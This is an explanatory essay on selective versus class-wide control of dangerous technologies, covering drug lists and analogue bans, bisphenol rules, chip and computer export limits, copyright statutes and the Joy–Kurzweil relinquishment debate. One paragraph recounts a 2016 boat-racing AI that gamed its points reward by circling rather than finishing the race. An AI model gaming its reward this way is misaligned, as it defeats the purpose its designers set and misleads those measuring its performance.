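# Selective and class-wide control of dangerous technologies: history and limits

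## What selective and class-wide control mean

Selective control of a dangerous technology means a rule that covers particular named or narrowly described products, systems or uses. Class-wide control means a rule that covers every member of a category, including members not yet made. For example, a law that bans fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, by name is selective, while a law that bans every drug in fentanyl's chemical family is class-wide. A chemist can avoid the selective ban by slightly altering the fentanyl molecule, but the class-wide ban still covers the altered drug.

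The line between selective and class-wide control is blurrier than the definitions suggest, because every rule is general to some degree. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) wrote in *Rules and the Rule of Law* that "There are no rules for particulars." Even the ban on fentanyl covers a class of sorts, since it applies to every gram that anyone will ever make, but it does not extend to new drugs.

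A rule's breadth, meaning how much it covers, is separate from its severity, meaning what it does to the things it covers. It may ban them, require a licence for them, or only oblige their makers to report them. A statute that names one drug and sends its makers to prison is narrow and severe. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, was broad and fairly mild. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, the order set reporting requirements for any model whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

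More severe controls also need more accurate class boundaries. A ban that covers the wrong drug may deprive patients of a medicine, whereas someone only has to fill in a form if a reporting duty covers the wrong model.

### Six ways to draw a class

Whoever writes a rule has to say what falls under it, and there are six main ways to do so:

- By a list of names. A drug law bans the substances on its schedule, the official list attached to the law.
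- By shared structure or design. A 2011 Nevada law covered cars that use artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive themselves.
- By effect or function. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans the distribution of any technology whose main function is to decrypt copyrighted works.
- By the purpose of the holder. A toxic chemical is an ordinary industrial material in a factory's tank and a weapon in the hands of an army that means to poison people with it.
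- By a threshold, a measured value above which the rule applies. In 1991 the US restricted exports of computers capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second.
- By a necessary input. In October 2022 the US began to require a licence for exports to China of the advanced chips that developers use to train AI models.

In practice, definitions often combine these methods. Nevada's definition described both a design (the sensors) and a function (the car drives itself). A list is inherently selective, though a long one can cover many products. Each of the other methods can cover products that do not exist yet.

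Controls based on structure, performance, function or purpose differ in what an inspector has to find out. A laboratory can establish a molecule's structure, and an engineer can measure a computer's speed. Determining function takes more judgement, because many things can do jobs that are not their main use. Purpose depends on what a person intends, which testing a chemical cannot reveal.

### Proxies and their errors

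Most of these definitions use a proxy, a feature that is easy to check and stands in for the danger the rule is meant to prevent. In 1991, the US used computer speed as a proxy because it wanted to keep other countries from designing missiles and nuclear weapons on American machines, and speed is easier to check than a buyer's plans.

The standard example of what can go wrong is a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park, which the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly keeps out cars, but it is unclear whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. New inventions keep adding to the penumbra, and each time somebody has to decide whether the word applies.

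A careful definition can leave fewer borderline cases. The US Code defines a vehicle as any contrivance "used, or capable of being used, as a means of transportation on land". The law professor Josh Blackman (2010), in *The “No Vehicles in the Park” riddle solved by the U.S. Code*, concluded that this settles the matter, because baby carriages, skateboards and wheelchairs are all vehicles under that definition. It does, but a park ban that used the definition would also exclude wheelchairs, which presumably nobody wanted.

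The park's ban on vehicles is clear, but it wrongly catches the wheelchair. A rule is overinclusive when it covers things outside its purpose, and underinclusive when it misses things within it. The same rule can be either, depending on its purpose. If the park rule exists to spare visitors from diesel fumes, as *The Governance Misspecification Problem* supposes, it is overinclusive because it also bans vehicles that emit none. If it exists to stop loud music, it is underinclusive because anyone can carry a speaker in by hand.

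Let D be the set of things a rule is meant to cover and R the set of things it does cover. The misses are the members of D outside R, and the false catches are the members of R outside D. Extending control from one product to a whole class enlarges R. If D stays fixed, this cannot increase the misses or reduce the false catches. Much of the dispute over class-wide control is about whether a given enlargement removes enough misses to justify the new false catches.

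Schauer thinks that rules normally produce some errors of both kinds. His example is a speed limit. An officer who tickets everyone driving above 55 miles per hour only has to measure speed, whereas an officer told to "ensure safe driving" has to judge what is safe for each car. Some people drive safely at 65 and others dangerously at 40. Legislators know this, and they know that some fifteen-year-olds would drive better than some adults, but they choose a number anyway because drivers can follow it and police can enforce it. In Schauer's view, the number is a rule only if officials apply it even when it gives the wrong answer. Otherwise it is a rule of thumb. The philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew, reviewing his book *Playing by the Rules*, notes that he does not regard over- and underinclusive rules as defective, though awkward cases raise the question of whether to keep or revise them.

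Hart's critic Lon Fuller wanted officials to look past a rule's words. He asked whether the park rule would keep out a working military truck if a group of patriots mounted it on a pedestal as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers another of Fuller's examples, since a truck on a pedestal is arguably no longer a vehicle. In that example, a railway station forbids sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger is clearly asleep, so the rule's words cover him even though it was not meant for people like him.

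An official who lets the passenger sleep is narrowing the rule. Widening a rule to cover something its words leave out looks like a bigger step. Schauer observes that a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign seems to assert less authority when it admits a well-behaved guide dog than when it uses the sign to turn away bears and pigs. He adds that the difference rests on a view about which official mistakes are worse. If that view is right, a court can more comfortably narrow a class that is too wide than extend a list to a product that is not on it. Extending the list is left to whoever has the power to amend it.

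A law can state its purpose directly instead of using a proxy, but a rule general enough to cover every technology may give designers little guidance. The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) illustrates this in *Recurring Dilemmas* with a series of increasingly general rules. The first requires every car to have anti-lock brakes, which favours one technology. The second requires every car to stop within a set distance on a wet road. This treats all existing brakes alike, but it would still ban a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The third prohibits harmful collisions with stationary objects, but it would still leave out some imaginable machine. The most general rule requires everyone to act so as to preserve human life. It would cover all future technologies but be almost no use to a car designer.

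Some broadly worded laws do work. Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act simply declares contracts and combinations in restraint of trade illegal, and judges have been interpreting that language for more than a century. Writers on technology law disagree about how often to copy this approach. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends rules about uses and impact, with sparing use of technical proxies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, dismissing technology-specific laws as "bespoke but brittle rules" and favoring the general tools of the common law.

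### When the proxy stops tracking the purpose

A legislature that sets a speed limit knows roughly what errors it is accepting. The Institute for Law and AI is concerned with a different problem, which it calls governance misspecification, where a legal rule relies on a proxy that does not serve the rule's purpose.

The term comes from AI safety research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which were easier to build into the training. The system learned to drive in circles and collect the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire, and it never finished the course. In the legal version, winning the race corresponds to the purpose of the law, the points to its text, and the boat's circling to what happens once people start living under that text.

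Two American copyright laws of the 1990s illustrate the difference between narrow and broad control. Congress wrote the narrow one, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, expecting digital tape recorders to be in every home soon. The Act required royalties on devices that copy "digital musical recordings", and it defined that phrase to exclude recordings on computer hard drives. When the record industry later sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply to the device.

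The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed six years after the 1992 law, banned decryption tools. One of its architects described the ban as carefully aimed at "black boxes", physical devices for piracy. Those devices never appeared, and pirates used free software instead. Because the ban covered any "technology" or "service", courts applied it to the software and even to hyperlinks leading to it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts this as a failure too, since Congress banned more than it intended and ran into the constitutional protection of free speech. The complaint about speech is fair, but calling the proxy a failure seems too harsh. The broad wording still covered the tools of piracy after they changed form, and covering such changes is the main purpose of a class-wide rule.

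Nevada's driverless-car law is a clearer example of a class defined too broadly. The state meant its demanding rules to apply only to fully autonomous vehicles, but the definition also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, which brake without waiting for the driver. Nevada had to repeal the law and write another.

Rules also fail through evasion and drift, which call for different responses. Evasion occurs when somebody changes a product or practice in order to fall outside the rule. Drift occurs when technology changes for other reasons and the rule no longer fits. Bennett Moses draws the distinction using tax law, where a lawyer who invents a loophole is trying to make the tax code underinclusive. The engineers who built railways and the Internet disrupted many laws without trying to escape any of them.

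Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, got around the October 2022 chip controls within about a year. It modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply with the new limits and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the controls to those chips, waiving the usual 30-day wait. An agency can keep updating its limits if it acts quickly, but designers can modify their chips to comply with each new limit. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues more generally that metrics degrade when people optimise for them, and that replacing each broken metric treats a recurring process as a series of isolated faults.

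The 1991 limit on computer exports was subject to drift. Ordinary commercial machines kept getting faster, and the government raised the limit from 195 million operations per second to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and, after three increases in 2000, 85,000 million. Between revisions, the controlled class grew without any decision to enlarge it, because more ordinary machines exceeded the fixed limit. By the late 1990s buyers could also link many cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so the rule also failed to restrict the computing power it was meant to control. The rule stayed in force until 2006.

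Better drafting cannot rule this out. Bennett Moses cites the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued that changes in the world can make it unclear how even the most carefully worded sentence applies. "Mother" was clear enough for custody law until in vitro fertilisation allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to bear the child. Periodic review helps more than clever drafting at the start, though *The Governance Misspecification Problem* concedes that agencies often treat their reviews as a formality.

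Drift can make evasion possible. Nobody developed the MP3 format to get round the Audio Home Recording Act, but the court in the Rio case recognised that, from then on, any manufacturer could escape the Act by passing music through a hard drive. A limit on training compute is vulnerable to both drift and evasion. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can exceed the limit. As algorithms improve, models below the limit can do what previously only models above it could, and a developer who would rather not file reports has a reason to stay just under it.

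## The argument for extending control to a class, and the objections

A government that must keep amending its list or moving its limit may be tempted to control the whole class at once. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed something similar on a very large scale. He was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things out of individual atoms) because he thought all three could produce things that copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many," he wrote. He also expected that small groups would need only knowledge to misuse these technologies, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information.

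Joy considered technical defences and rejected them. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had suggested a sort of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators, but Joy feared it would attack the biosphere itself. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he concluded. He meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge."

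The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied six months later in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He agreed that the dangers were real, and often defended Joy against people who thought them impossible. But he objected to the breadth of Joy's remedy, which he took to be abandoning whole fields. "At what level are we to relinquish technology?" he asked. He argued that nanotechnology resulted from a trend towards smaller parts in every industry, and that many unconnected projects were pursuing it, so there was no single programme to shut down. He also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists.

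Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that nanotechnologists should not build physical things that can replicate in a natural environment. Another example was a ban on replicators that carry their own copying instructions. In Ralph Merkle's Broadcast Architecture design, each device would have to get those instructions from a secure central server.

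Despite the name, fine-grained relinquishment is a form of class-wide control. The Foresight guideline covers every free-living replicator that anyone might build. It is narrower than a ban on nanotechnology because it applies only to the dangerous ability. That ability cannot always be separated from the rest of a field, though. Kurzweil conceded that the Broadcast Architecture is impossible in biology, where organisms carry their own instructions, and he expected a laboratory-made pathogen to be the earliest danger.

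### Six premises

Any class-wide rule, whether Joy's or Kurzweil's, depends on six premises:

1. The members of the class share what makes one of them dangerous.
2. Lawmakers can state the boundary so that makers and enforcers agree on it.
3. Leaving the class costs a maker more than leaving a list.
4. Lawmakers can exempt lawful uses without reopening the gap.
5. Enforcers can detect breaches and punish them.
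6. Those able to build the technology will accept the rule and keep to it.

If all six are true, the rule will stop substitutes that a list would let through. It may still do more harm by blocking useful medicines or machines than it prevents.

Joy proposed self-replication as the danger the three fields share. Kurzweil pointed out that computer viruses also replicate, and he estimated their damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. Joy had already granted that replication within a network can at worst take the network down, and he was worried about replication in the physical world. Many useful products of the three fields do not replicate at all. By 2000, biotechnology had given patients human insulin and better AIDS treatments, and a ban on the field would have stopped such work along with the creation of pathogens.

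One reply is to define the class by the dangerous ability, as the Foresight guideline does. The members then share the danger by definition, but somebody has to work out whether a device could replicate in the wild, preferably before anyone builds it. Joy replied that if the unlimited pursuit of knowledge puts everyone in danger of extinction, people should reconsider even their commitment to open enquiry. That would justify controlling a class with many harmless members, but only if the danger is likely enough, and Joy relied on other people's rough guesses of how likely it is.

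The best argument that class-wide rules make a boundary easier to state comes from the study of war. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked how enemies who cannot negotiate still observe limits, such as not using gas in the Second World War. "Some gas", he wrote, "raises complicated questions of how much, where, under what circumstances", whereas "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous". Allowing gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, could have made sense, but neither side could be sure that the other would settle on the same limit. Schelling concluded that tacit agreements need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. In *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he applied the point to a limited use of nuclear weapons: "Ten nuclears?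 Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?"

Lawmakers are in a better position than Schelling's generals, because they can write definitions as long as they like and courts can settle doubtful cases. Schelling thought that parties who can talk to each other are also drawn to obvious lines, though less strongly. The bigger problem is that "no gas" was clear because everybody already knew what gas was. A ban on all dangerous software would be just as absolute, but nobody would know what it covered.

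The clearest line may also be in the wrong place. Schelling asked why a one-kiloton nuclear bomb should be so different from ordinary bombs with the same explosive force, and answered only that "Everybody knows the difference." That shared recognition was enough to make the line hold, although the damage on either side of it could be similar. He accepted that the only limit two sides can agree on may be a needless nuisance to both. So a government may have to choose between the class that people recognise most easily and the class whose members share the danger, and the recognisable one will often be overinclusive. A numerical limit can also work if it is widely recognised, as with the thirty-eighth parallel in Korea, which was arbitrary but on everybody's map.

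The third premise, about the cost of leaving, is nearly always true, but it supports the wider rule only in some cases. Suppose a maker can earn *v* by selling a substitute, and must spend *a* to design one that is off the list or *b* to design one that is outside the class. If the class contains everything on the list, any product outside the class is also off the list, so *b* is at least as large as *a*. But the wider rule changes what the maker does only when *v* lies between *a* and *b*. If *v* is less than *a*, the list alone is enough to deter the maker. If *v* is more than *b*, the maker can still profit by designing a substitute outside the class.

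Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, doubts that technology-specific rules are very hard to escape. In *Law Proofing the Future* he complains that such rules govern one technological path and leave "nearly identical conduct, accomplished some other way, untouched". His example is Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which shields websites, but not offline businesses, from lawsuits over what their users or customers write. Some products will fall just outside a larger class too, and the nearest may be worse than the one the government set out to ban. Defenders of class-wide control can answer that it only has to make escape slow or expensive. Whether it does depends on the technology, since a chemist may have thousands of other molecules to try, while a bomb-maker has few alternatives to uranium and plutonium.

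Exemptions bring back some of the trouble that a clear boundary removes, because each one turns "no gas" into "some gas". Joy recognized this difficulty, writing that nuclear technology in 1945 divided fairly well into civilian and military uses, and that national laboratories could do the military research in secret. The newer fields do not divide this way, and they have large commercial markets. Kurzweil quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, on the impossibility of keeping the good parts of technology without the bad, and agreed that the two are entangled. A government can reduce the risk by exempting licensed users, at known sites and for limited quantities, rather than any product labeled for a lawful use. This lets medical research continue, but only if someone keeps checking the users.

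Verification gets harder as exemptions multiply. Joy's rule of thumb was that it is as difficult as telling the forbidden activity from the legitimate one. Under a total ban, finding the technology proves a breach, but if thousands of laboratories may have it, inspectors have to find out what each one is doing with it. Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and online as well as in buildings. He also wanted a code of ethics under which scientists would report their colleagues. He admitted that people would lose privacy and companies would lose some of their secrets. His model is weaker than it sounds, because the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors.

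The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, replied to Joy that nuclear weapons had spread even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He asked how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group in the world. He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" that coercion would turn into a dystopia. The usual answer is that enforcement does not have to be perfect, since a speed limit saves lives even though plenty of drivers break it. But Joy feared technologies that copy themselves, and one undetected breach could be enough. The features that alarmed him also make a ban hard to enforce, because these technologies need no rare materials and one copy becomes many.

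Joy's hopeful example of people giving up a technology they could build was the US decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. The weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but rogue states or terrorists could then have copied them easily, so the country was safer without them. Kurzweil thought that commercial technologies were different, and that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for a company or a nation. Joy also feared an arms race. He recalled that a plan to put nuclear weapons work under an international agency had failed in 1946, and that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb three years later.

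Schelling's work suggests that rivals can keep to a rule without trusting each other. Governments with few moral scruples largely observed the Geneva conventions during the Second World War, in his view because they wanted the same treatment in return. Such reciprocity works only if each side can notice when the other cheats and respond. It would do little to restrain a government that expected to win outright with its first breach.

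### What would count as evidence

The history of earlier controls can test all six premises, provided that one knows what to look for.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | New members of the class do the same kind of harm as the first | Many members are harmless, or useful in ways the first was not |
| Agreed boundary | Makers, inspectors and judges classify a new product alike | They disagree, and lawmakers keep rewriting the definition |
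| Costly exit | Substitutes become rarer, weaker or more expensive | Equally good substitutes appear just outside the class |
| Safe exemptions | Lawful users carry on, and little leaks from them | Makers relabel forbidden products, or lawful work stops |
| Detection and punishment | Inspectors find hidden breaches, and penalties follow | Breaches come to light years later, through defectors or accidents |
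| Acceptance | Parties give up something they had and wanted | Capable parties stay out, or leave when the rule starts to cost them |

Some of this evidence is easy to misread. A low number of recorded breaches may mean that people are obeying the rule or that nobody is checking. A ban that every government keeps may cover a weapon that none of them wanted, and its success is then little evidence that a ban on a weapon governments do want would hold. Substitutes may also disappear because customers lost interest rather than because of the rule. The most useful comparison is therefore between a list and the class-wide rule that replaced it, for the same product in the same country, although other things may have changed too.

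### Regulating conduct instead

A rival view holds that lawmakers should usually prohibit harmful conduct and leave technologies alone. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses points out that existing law already applies to everything people do with new devices. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or the latest invention, and most inventions require no new law. In a 2013 article, she examined the problems with treating "technology" as a regulatory target. A conduct rule has an advantage over controls on listed products or a class of products, since nobody can escape a law against murder by redesigning the weapon.

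Dickinson argues that the law did not need a new category for defamation by machine when OpenAI's ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. He reasons that liability for defamation depends on publication and fault, and a company can be at fault for designing its product badly or for leaving a falsehood up after learning of it. Self-driving car accidents are harder cases because it may be impossible to trace a crash to anyone's mistake. He says courts could still hold makers liable without proof of fault, or presume carelessness and require the maker to disprove it.

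He also opposes technology-specific laws because of how they are written and enforced. He argues that lawmakers know less than the companies they regulate and have to ask those companies for advice, so the rules tend to suit large firms. Agencies cannot pursue every violation, and a broad statute lets them choose whom to pursue. He would let innovation go ahead until it "demonstrably causes harm".

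Dickinson's main cautionary tale is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at people who break into government computers. In 1996 Congress extended it to practically every machine on the internet. The Act punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and as computers became common at work, that phrase arguably made it a crime for an employee to check personal email against company policy. The Supreme Court narrowed the phrase's meaning in 2021, in the case of a policeman who had searched a licence-plate database for private reasons. The Act's history shows how a law's reach can grow as a technology spreads. But the vague phrase that caused much of the trouble describes conduct, so rules about conduct can overreach too.

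A more serious weakness is that Dickinson wants legal restrictions to follow innovation. That is reasonable when a court can compensate the victims, and the technological scares he describes, over novels, comic books and elevators, involved limited harms or none. But nobody could sue after the sort of catastrophe that Joy had in mind. Legislators can forbid dangerous acts, such as preparing to release a pathogen, before they do damage. To enforce such a law in time, however, the police need to know who holds pathogens, which again means controlling the technology.

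*Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* takes a middle position. It recommends asking how a particular use of AI changes what people do and whether that change justifies new regulation, while still considering the technology itself. Existing law will often be enough for ordinary fraud and libel. The case for class-wide control is strongest where the harm would be too large or too sudden for a court to remedy.

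### Acting too early or too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described the timing problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can easily change a technology's course early on, but does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. Lawmakers who try to control a whole class early have few examples from which to judge what its members share or where to put the boundary. If they wait, they have plenty of examples, but also more lawful users to exempt and more makers with a reason to refuse.

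Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* for waiting, at least for AI, because they think good policy comes from experience. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany warns that legislating too early may discourage discoveries, but legislating too late may allow harm to spread and create a new set of billionaires ready to capture the regulators. This weakens Dickinson's argument from capture, because firms that grow rich during the wait will have more money to spend on shaping the eventual rules.

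Scholars also disagree about whether legislatures are more likely to overreact or to do too little. Dickinson thinks they panic. The law professors Gould and Van Loo (2025), in *Legislating for the Future*, think Congress does too little about future threats. In a passage that the consumer group Public Citizen quotes, they observe that members of Congress focus on the next election, while preventing future harm imposes costs now on businesses that will organise against the law. Both views could be right, since politicians may overreact to a scandal in the news and ignore a danger that has yet to cause harm. A rule for products nobody has made mostly addresses dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, so legislatures seem more likely to neglect them than to overreact.

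Gould and Van Loo recommend that Congress write laws that update themselves through automatic triggers, and that it give agencies authority over unforeseen threats. With a trigger, a legislature could pass a class-wide rule early and have it take effect only when some measured sign of danger appeared, though that sign would be another proxy that could stop tracking the danger. Gould and Van Loo also recommend minimum standards that agencies may raise but never lower, to guard against captured or idle regulators. Such minimums could backfire when a technology advances quickly. Under one, officials would have had to ask Congress each time they wanted to relax the 1991 limit on computer exports as ordinary machines overtook it.

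## Lists of named products and the substitutes that follow them

Governments usually begin with a list of named products, because a list is easy to follow and enforce. The League of Nations' *International Opium Convention* (1925) named the manufactured drugs it covered, among them morphine, cocaine and heroin, and gave their chemical formulas. A dealer could find out in advance whether he needed a licence, and a laboratory could tell the police whether a powder was heroin. A prosecutor working from such a list has to prove only what the substance is, because its harmfulness was decided when the list was drawn up.

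With a list, officials also have to look at the evidence on each item and can treat some items more strictly than others. At the conference that drafted the 1925 treaty, the United States wanted to ban the manufacture of heroin. According to *Heroin and the International Conferences on Narcotics of 1925 and 1931* (1953), a United Nations history, the conference's medical experts thought that only a worldwide medical enquiry could justify a ban. Instead of a ban, the delegates exempted weak preparations of morphine and cocaine from the treaty but covered every preparation containing any amount of heroin. In 1931 a panel of specialists concluded that medicine could do without heroin, and Austria proposed a ban. The proposal failed when a committee split nine votes to nine.

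The chemical industry still argues for judging substances one at a time. Kimbrough, in *Should potentially harmful chemicals be appraised by class*, quotes the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, as saying that chemicals in a broad class "do not share uniform hazard, exposure, or risk characteristics". That is often true, but manufacturers can go on selling related chemicals while regulators study one, and a 2020 inventory counted 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered for commercial production.

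### Heroin and the other morphine esters

The drug treaty signed at The Hague in 1912 covered new derivatives of morphine if "generally recognized" research had found them as harmful as the drugs already controlled. *Esters of Morphine* (1953), a United Nations paper, points out that the treaty set up no body to decide which research qualified, which made the clause nearly useless. The 1925 convention dropped the clause and named only one derivative, heroin.

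Heroin is a morphine ester. European manufacturers turned to other morphine esters, chiefly benzoylmorphine, which was as addictive as heroin and had no medical use. In 1928 six tons of it went to the port of Dairen, bound for China, and officials seized less than a quarter. The League's staff estimated that between 1925 and 1929 about 36 tons of morphine reached the illicit trade as esters, or possibly as other drugs outside the treaty. A League board estimated about 12 tons for 1929 alone, but would not vouch for the number.

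The 1925 convention had a procedure for adding drugs. The League's Health Committee had to consult a medical office in Paris and report to the League's Council, which then recommended the addition to governments. The addition bound only the governments that accepted it. *Esters of Morphine* says the procedure took at least a year and a half.

The Health Committee used this slow procedure to add the whole family at once. In 1928 it recommended control of benzoylmorphine and "the morphine esters generally", and in 1929 it specified that this meant every ester, but kept the option of exempting any that proved harmless. The League of Nations' *Application of Articles 8 and 10 of the International Opium Convention* (1930) extended the recommendation to the esters' salts and to preparations of any strength. A new convention in 1931 listed the esters as a group. Before then, a new derivative was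 outside the treaty until somebody found it harmful, but Article 11 of the 1931 convention barred trade in new products derived from certain opium and coca alkaloids until a government was satisfied that they had medical or scientific value.

Production of the substitutes fell where governments applied the wider rule. German firms converted 18.6 tons of morphine into drugs outside the treaty in 1929, 9.1 tons in 1930, when Germany imposed controls, and 4.1 tons in 1931. What remained was mostly codeine and a similar medicine. Swiss production fell from about 5.5 tons to 2 tons in one year. Since the drugs and the countries stayed the same while the rule changed, this is fairly strong evidence that the class-wide rule worked. But these governments were dealing with licensed factories that reported their output, and the figures would not include production by secret laboratories that took over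 the business.

### Synthetic cannabinoids

Synthetic cannabinoids are laboratory-made drugs that act on the same brain receptors as cannabis. Their makers are much harder to count than the German drug firms. EMCDDA's *New psychoactive substances*, a history by the European Union's drugs agency, dates the period of "legal highs" to 2008–2015, when sellers openly offered drugs that the law did not yet name. The agency, now called the EUDA, recorded 9 new cannabinoids in 2023 (EUDA's *New psychoactive substances*, 2024), 20 in 2024 (EUDA's *New psychoactive substances*, 2025) and 27 in 2025, which brought the total to 304 (EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026*, 2026).

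By August 2026, laboratories and governments in 155 countries and territories had reported 1,525 new psychoactive substances of all kinds to the UN drugs office (UNODC, 2026). Synthetic cannabinoids made up 24 per cent of those that first appeared in 2025–26. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) found 755 new psychoactive substances on the market in 2024, 118 of them never seen before.

These counts exaggerate the problem in some ways. A running total can only rise, and laboratories find more substances when more laboratories are looking. Many new drugs sell in tiny amounts, and five substances made up almost 90 per cent of the quantity that EU police and customs reported in 2024.

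HHC, one of those five, shows how slow international listing is. It is a semi-synthetic cannabinoid, a modified form of a compound found in the cannabis plant, and it reached Europe in 2022. A World Health Organization committee recommended international control in November 2024, and control followed in December 2025. By then at least 22 EU countries had banned HHC themselves, and close relatives such as HHC-P had been widely available for a year or more. UNODC says that a new drug lasts less than two years on average in a national market, which means many will have disappeared from it before a process this slow ends. The EUDA also connects the boom in semi-synthetics with the legalisation of hemp in the United States in 2018, so listing was not the only cause.

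National lists are faster but have the same weakness. The Netherlands banned 3-MMC, a stimulant from a different family, the cathinones. In the first half of 2024, drug-checking services in ten EU countries found that half of the samples sold as 3-MMC contained its unlisted relative 2-MMC. The Dutch government responded in July 2025 with a rule covering synthetic cathinones as a class. The EU continued to list substances by name and added 2-MMC and two other cathinones in January 2026.

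China, the source of much of Europe's supply, introduced a class-wide rule for synthetic cannabinoids in July 2021. Producers tried a family of compounds outside the definition, the OXIZIDs, but these never became widespread. EU countries seized 503 kilograms of synthetic cannabinoid powder in 2022, only 10 in 2023, and 159 in 2024. Most of the 2024 total may have been MDMB-4en-PINACA, one of the drugs that dominated the market before China's rule, since authorities in the Netherlands seized over 107 kilograms of it that year. The EUDA sees signs that production has moved to Europe. It seems that the rule stopped producers from evading control in the usual way, by inventing a substitute, and that some then made known drugs elsewhere.

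### Bisphenols

Companies that obey the law also switch to substitutes. Manufacturers used bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that interferes with hormones, in plastics, food-can linings and the thermal paper of till receipts. In 2016 the European Commission decided to restrict it in thermal paper from January 2020, mainly to protect cashiers. Paper makers had three years to prepare, and many switched to bisphenol S, a similar chemical that researchers have also linked to hormone disruption.

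The EU's chemicals agency, ECHA, reported that sales of thermal paper made with bisphenol S rose from 15,000 to 34,000 tonnes in 2017 and reached 187,000 tonnes in 2019. ECHA's *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* found that in 2019, before the ban on bisphenol A began, bisphenol S overtook it as the main developer, the ingredient that makes the print appear. Chemycal's *Bisphenol S has replaced bisphenol A in thermal paper*, a summary of the agency's findings, gives a forecast that bisphenol S would be in 61 per cent of EU thermal paper by 2022.

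Switzerland banned bisphenol A and bisphenol S in thermal paper from 2020. *Evaluating the efficiency of the 2020 ban of BPA and BPS* compared paper from 2013–14 with paper from 2021. The share containing bisphenol A fell from 82.2 to 10.8 per cent, while the share containing bisphenol S rose from 3.1 to 19.1 per cent, even though it was now illegal. Most of the market had moved to the developer Pergafast 201. Bisphenol S took a far smaller share than in the EU forecast, which suggests that naming the obvious substitute in advance helped. But nearly a third of the paper still broke the law in the year after the ban began, so enforcement mattered as well as the wording.

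The EU has since moved towards controlling bisphenols as a group. In 2022 the Commission announced plans to ban them all, according to Kimbrough. The rule it adopted in December 2024, Regulation 2024/3190, is narrower. It bans bisphenol A from most materials that touch food and extends the ban to other bisphenols that the EU has officially classified as serious hazards, for example because they harm fertility. Regulators do not have to write a new ban for each substitute, but they still have to gather evidence on it and classify it.

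Washington state went further by banning bisphenols as a class in products such as drink cans and thermal paper, according to EHN's *Regulating chemicals by class*. The state defines a bisphenol as a chemical with two phenol rings joined by a single atom. This definition covers dozens of chemicals, including bisphenol S, but misses BADGE, an ingredient of can linings that has a different structure and may be similarly harmful. The state also exempted tetramethyl bisphenol F after studies suggested that it was safer, though some scientists are unconvinced. Washington accepted that its definition might miss a few harmful chemicals and include a few safer ones so that it would not have to judge dozens of chemicals separately.

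### Digital tape and the MP3 player

A narrow rule can also fail because technology changes and the rule does not, as happened to the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 when MP3 players appeared. The Act had settled a dispute between record companies and the makers of recorders over whether taping music at home was illegal, as the record companies said. Congress let people make copies in return for a royalty on digital recorders, and it also wanted the machines to block copies of copies.

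The Act described the expected machines in detail, but digital tape never caught on with the public. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts how the music industry proposed several broader readings of the definition to the court in the Rio case. The judges rejected them as contrary to the plain words, and the Act was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it. Only Congress could have added the new players, and it would have had to reopen the bargain between the two industries.

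This sort of failure is easier to repair than the failures in the drug cases, because new music formats appear about once a decade and no one was preparing another device to escape the next amendment. One timely change to the definition might have kept the Act effective for years.

### A simple model of listing and substitution

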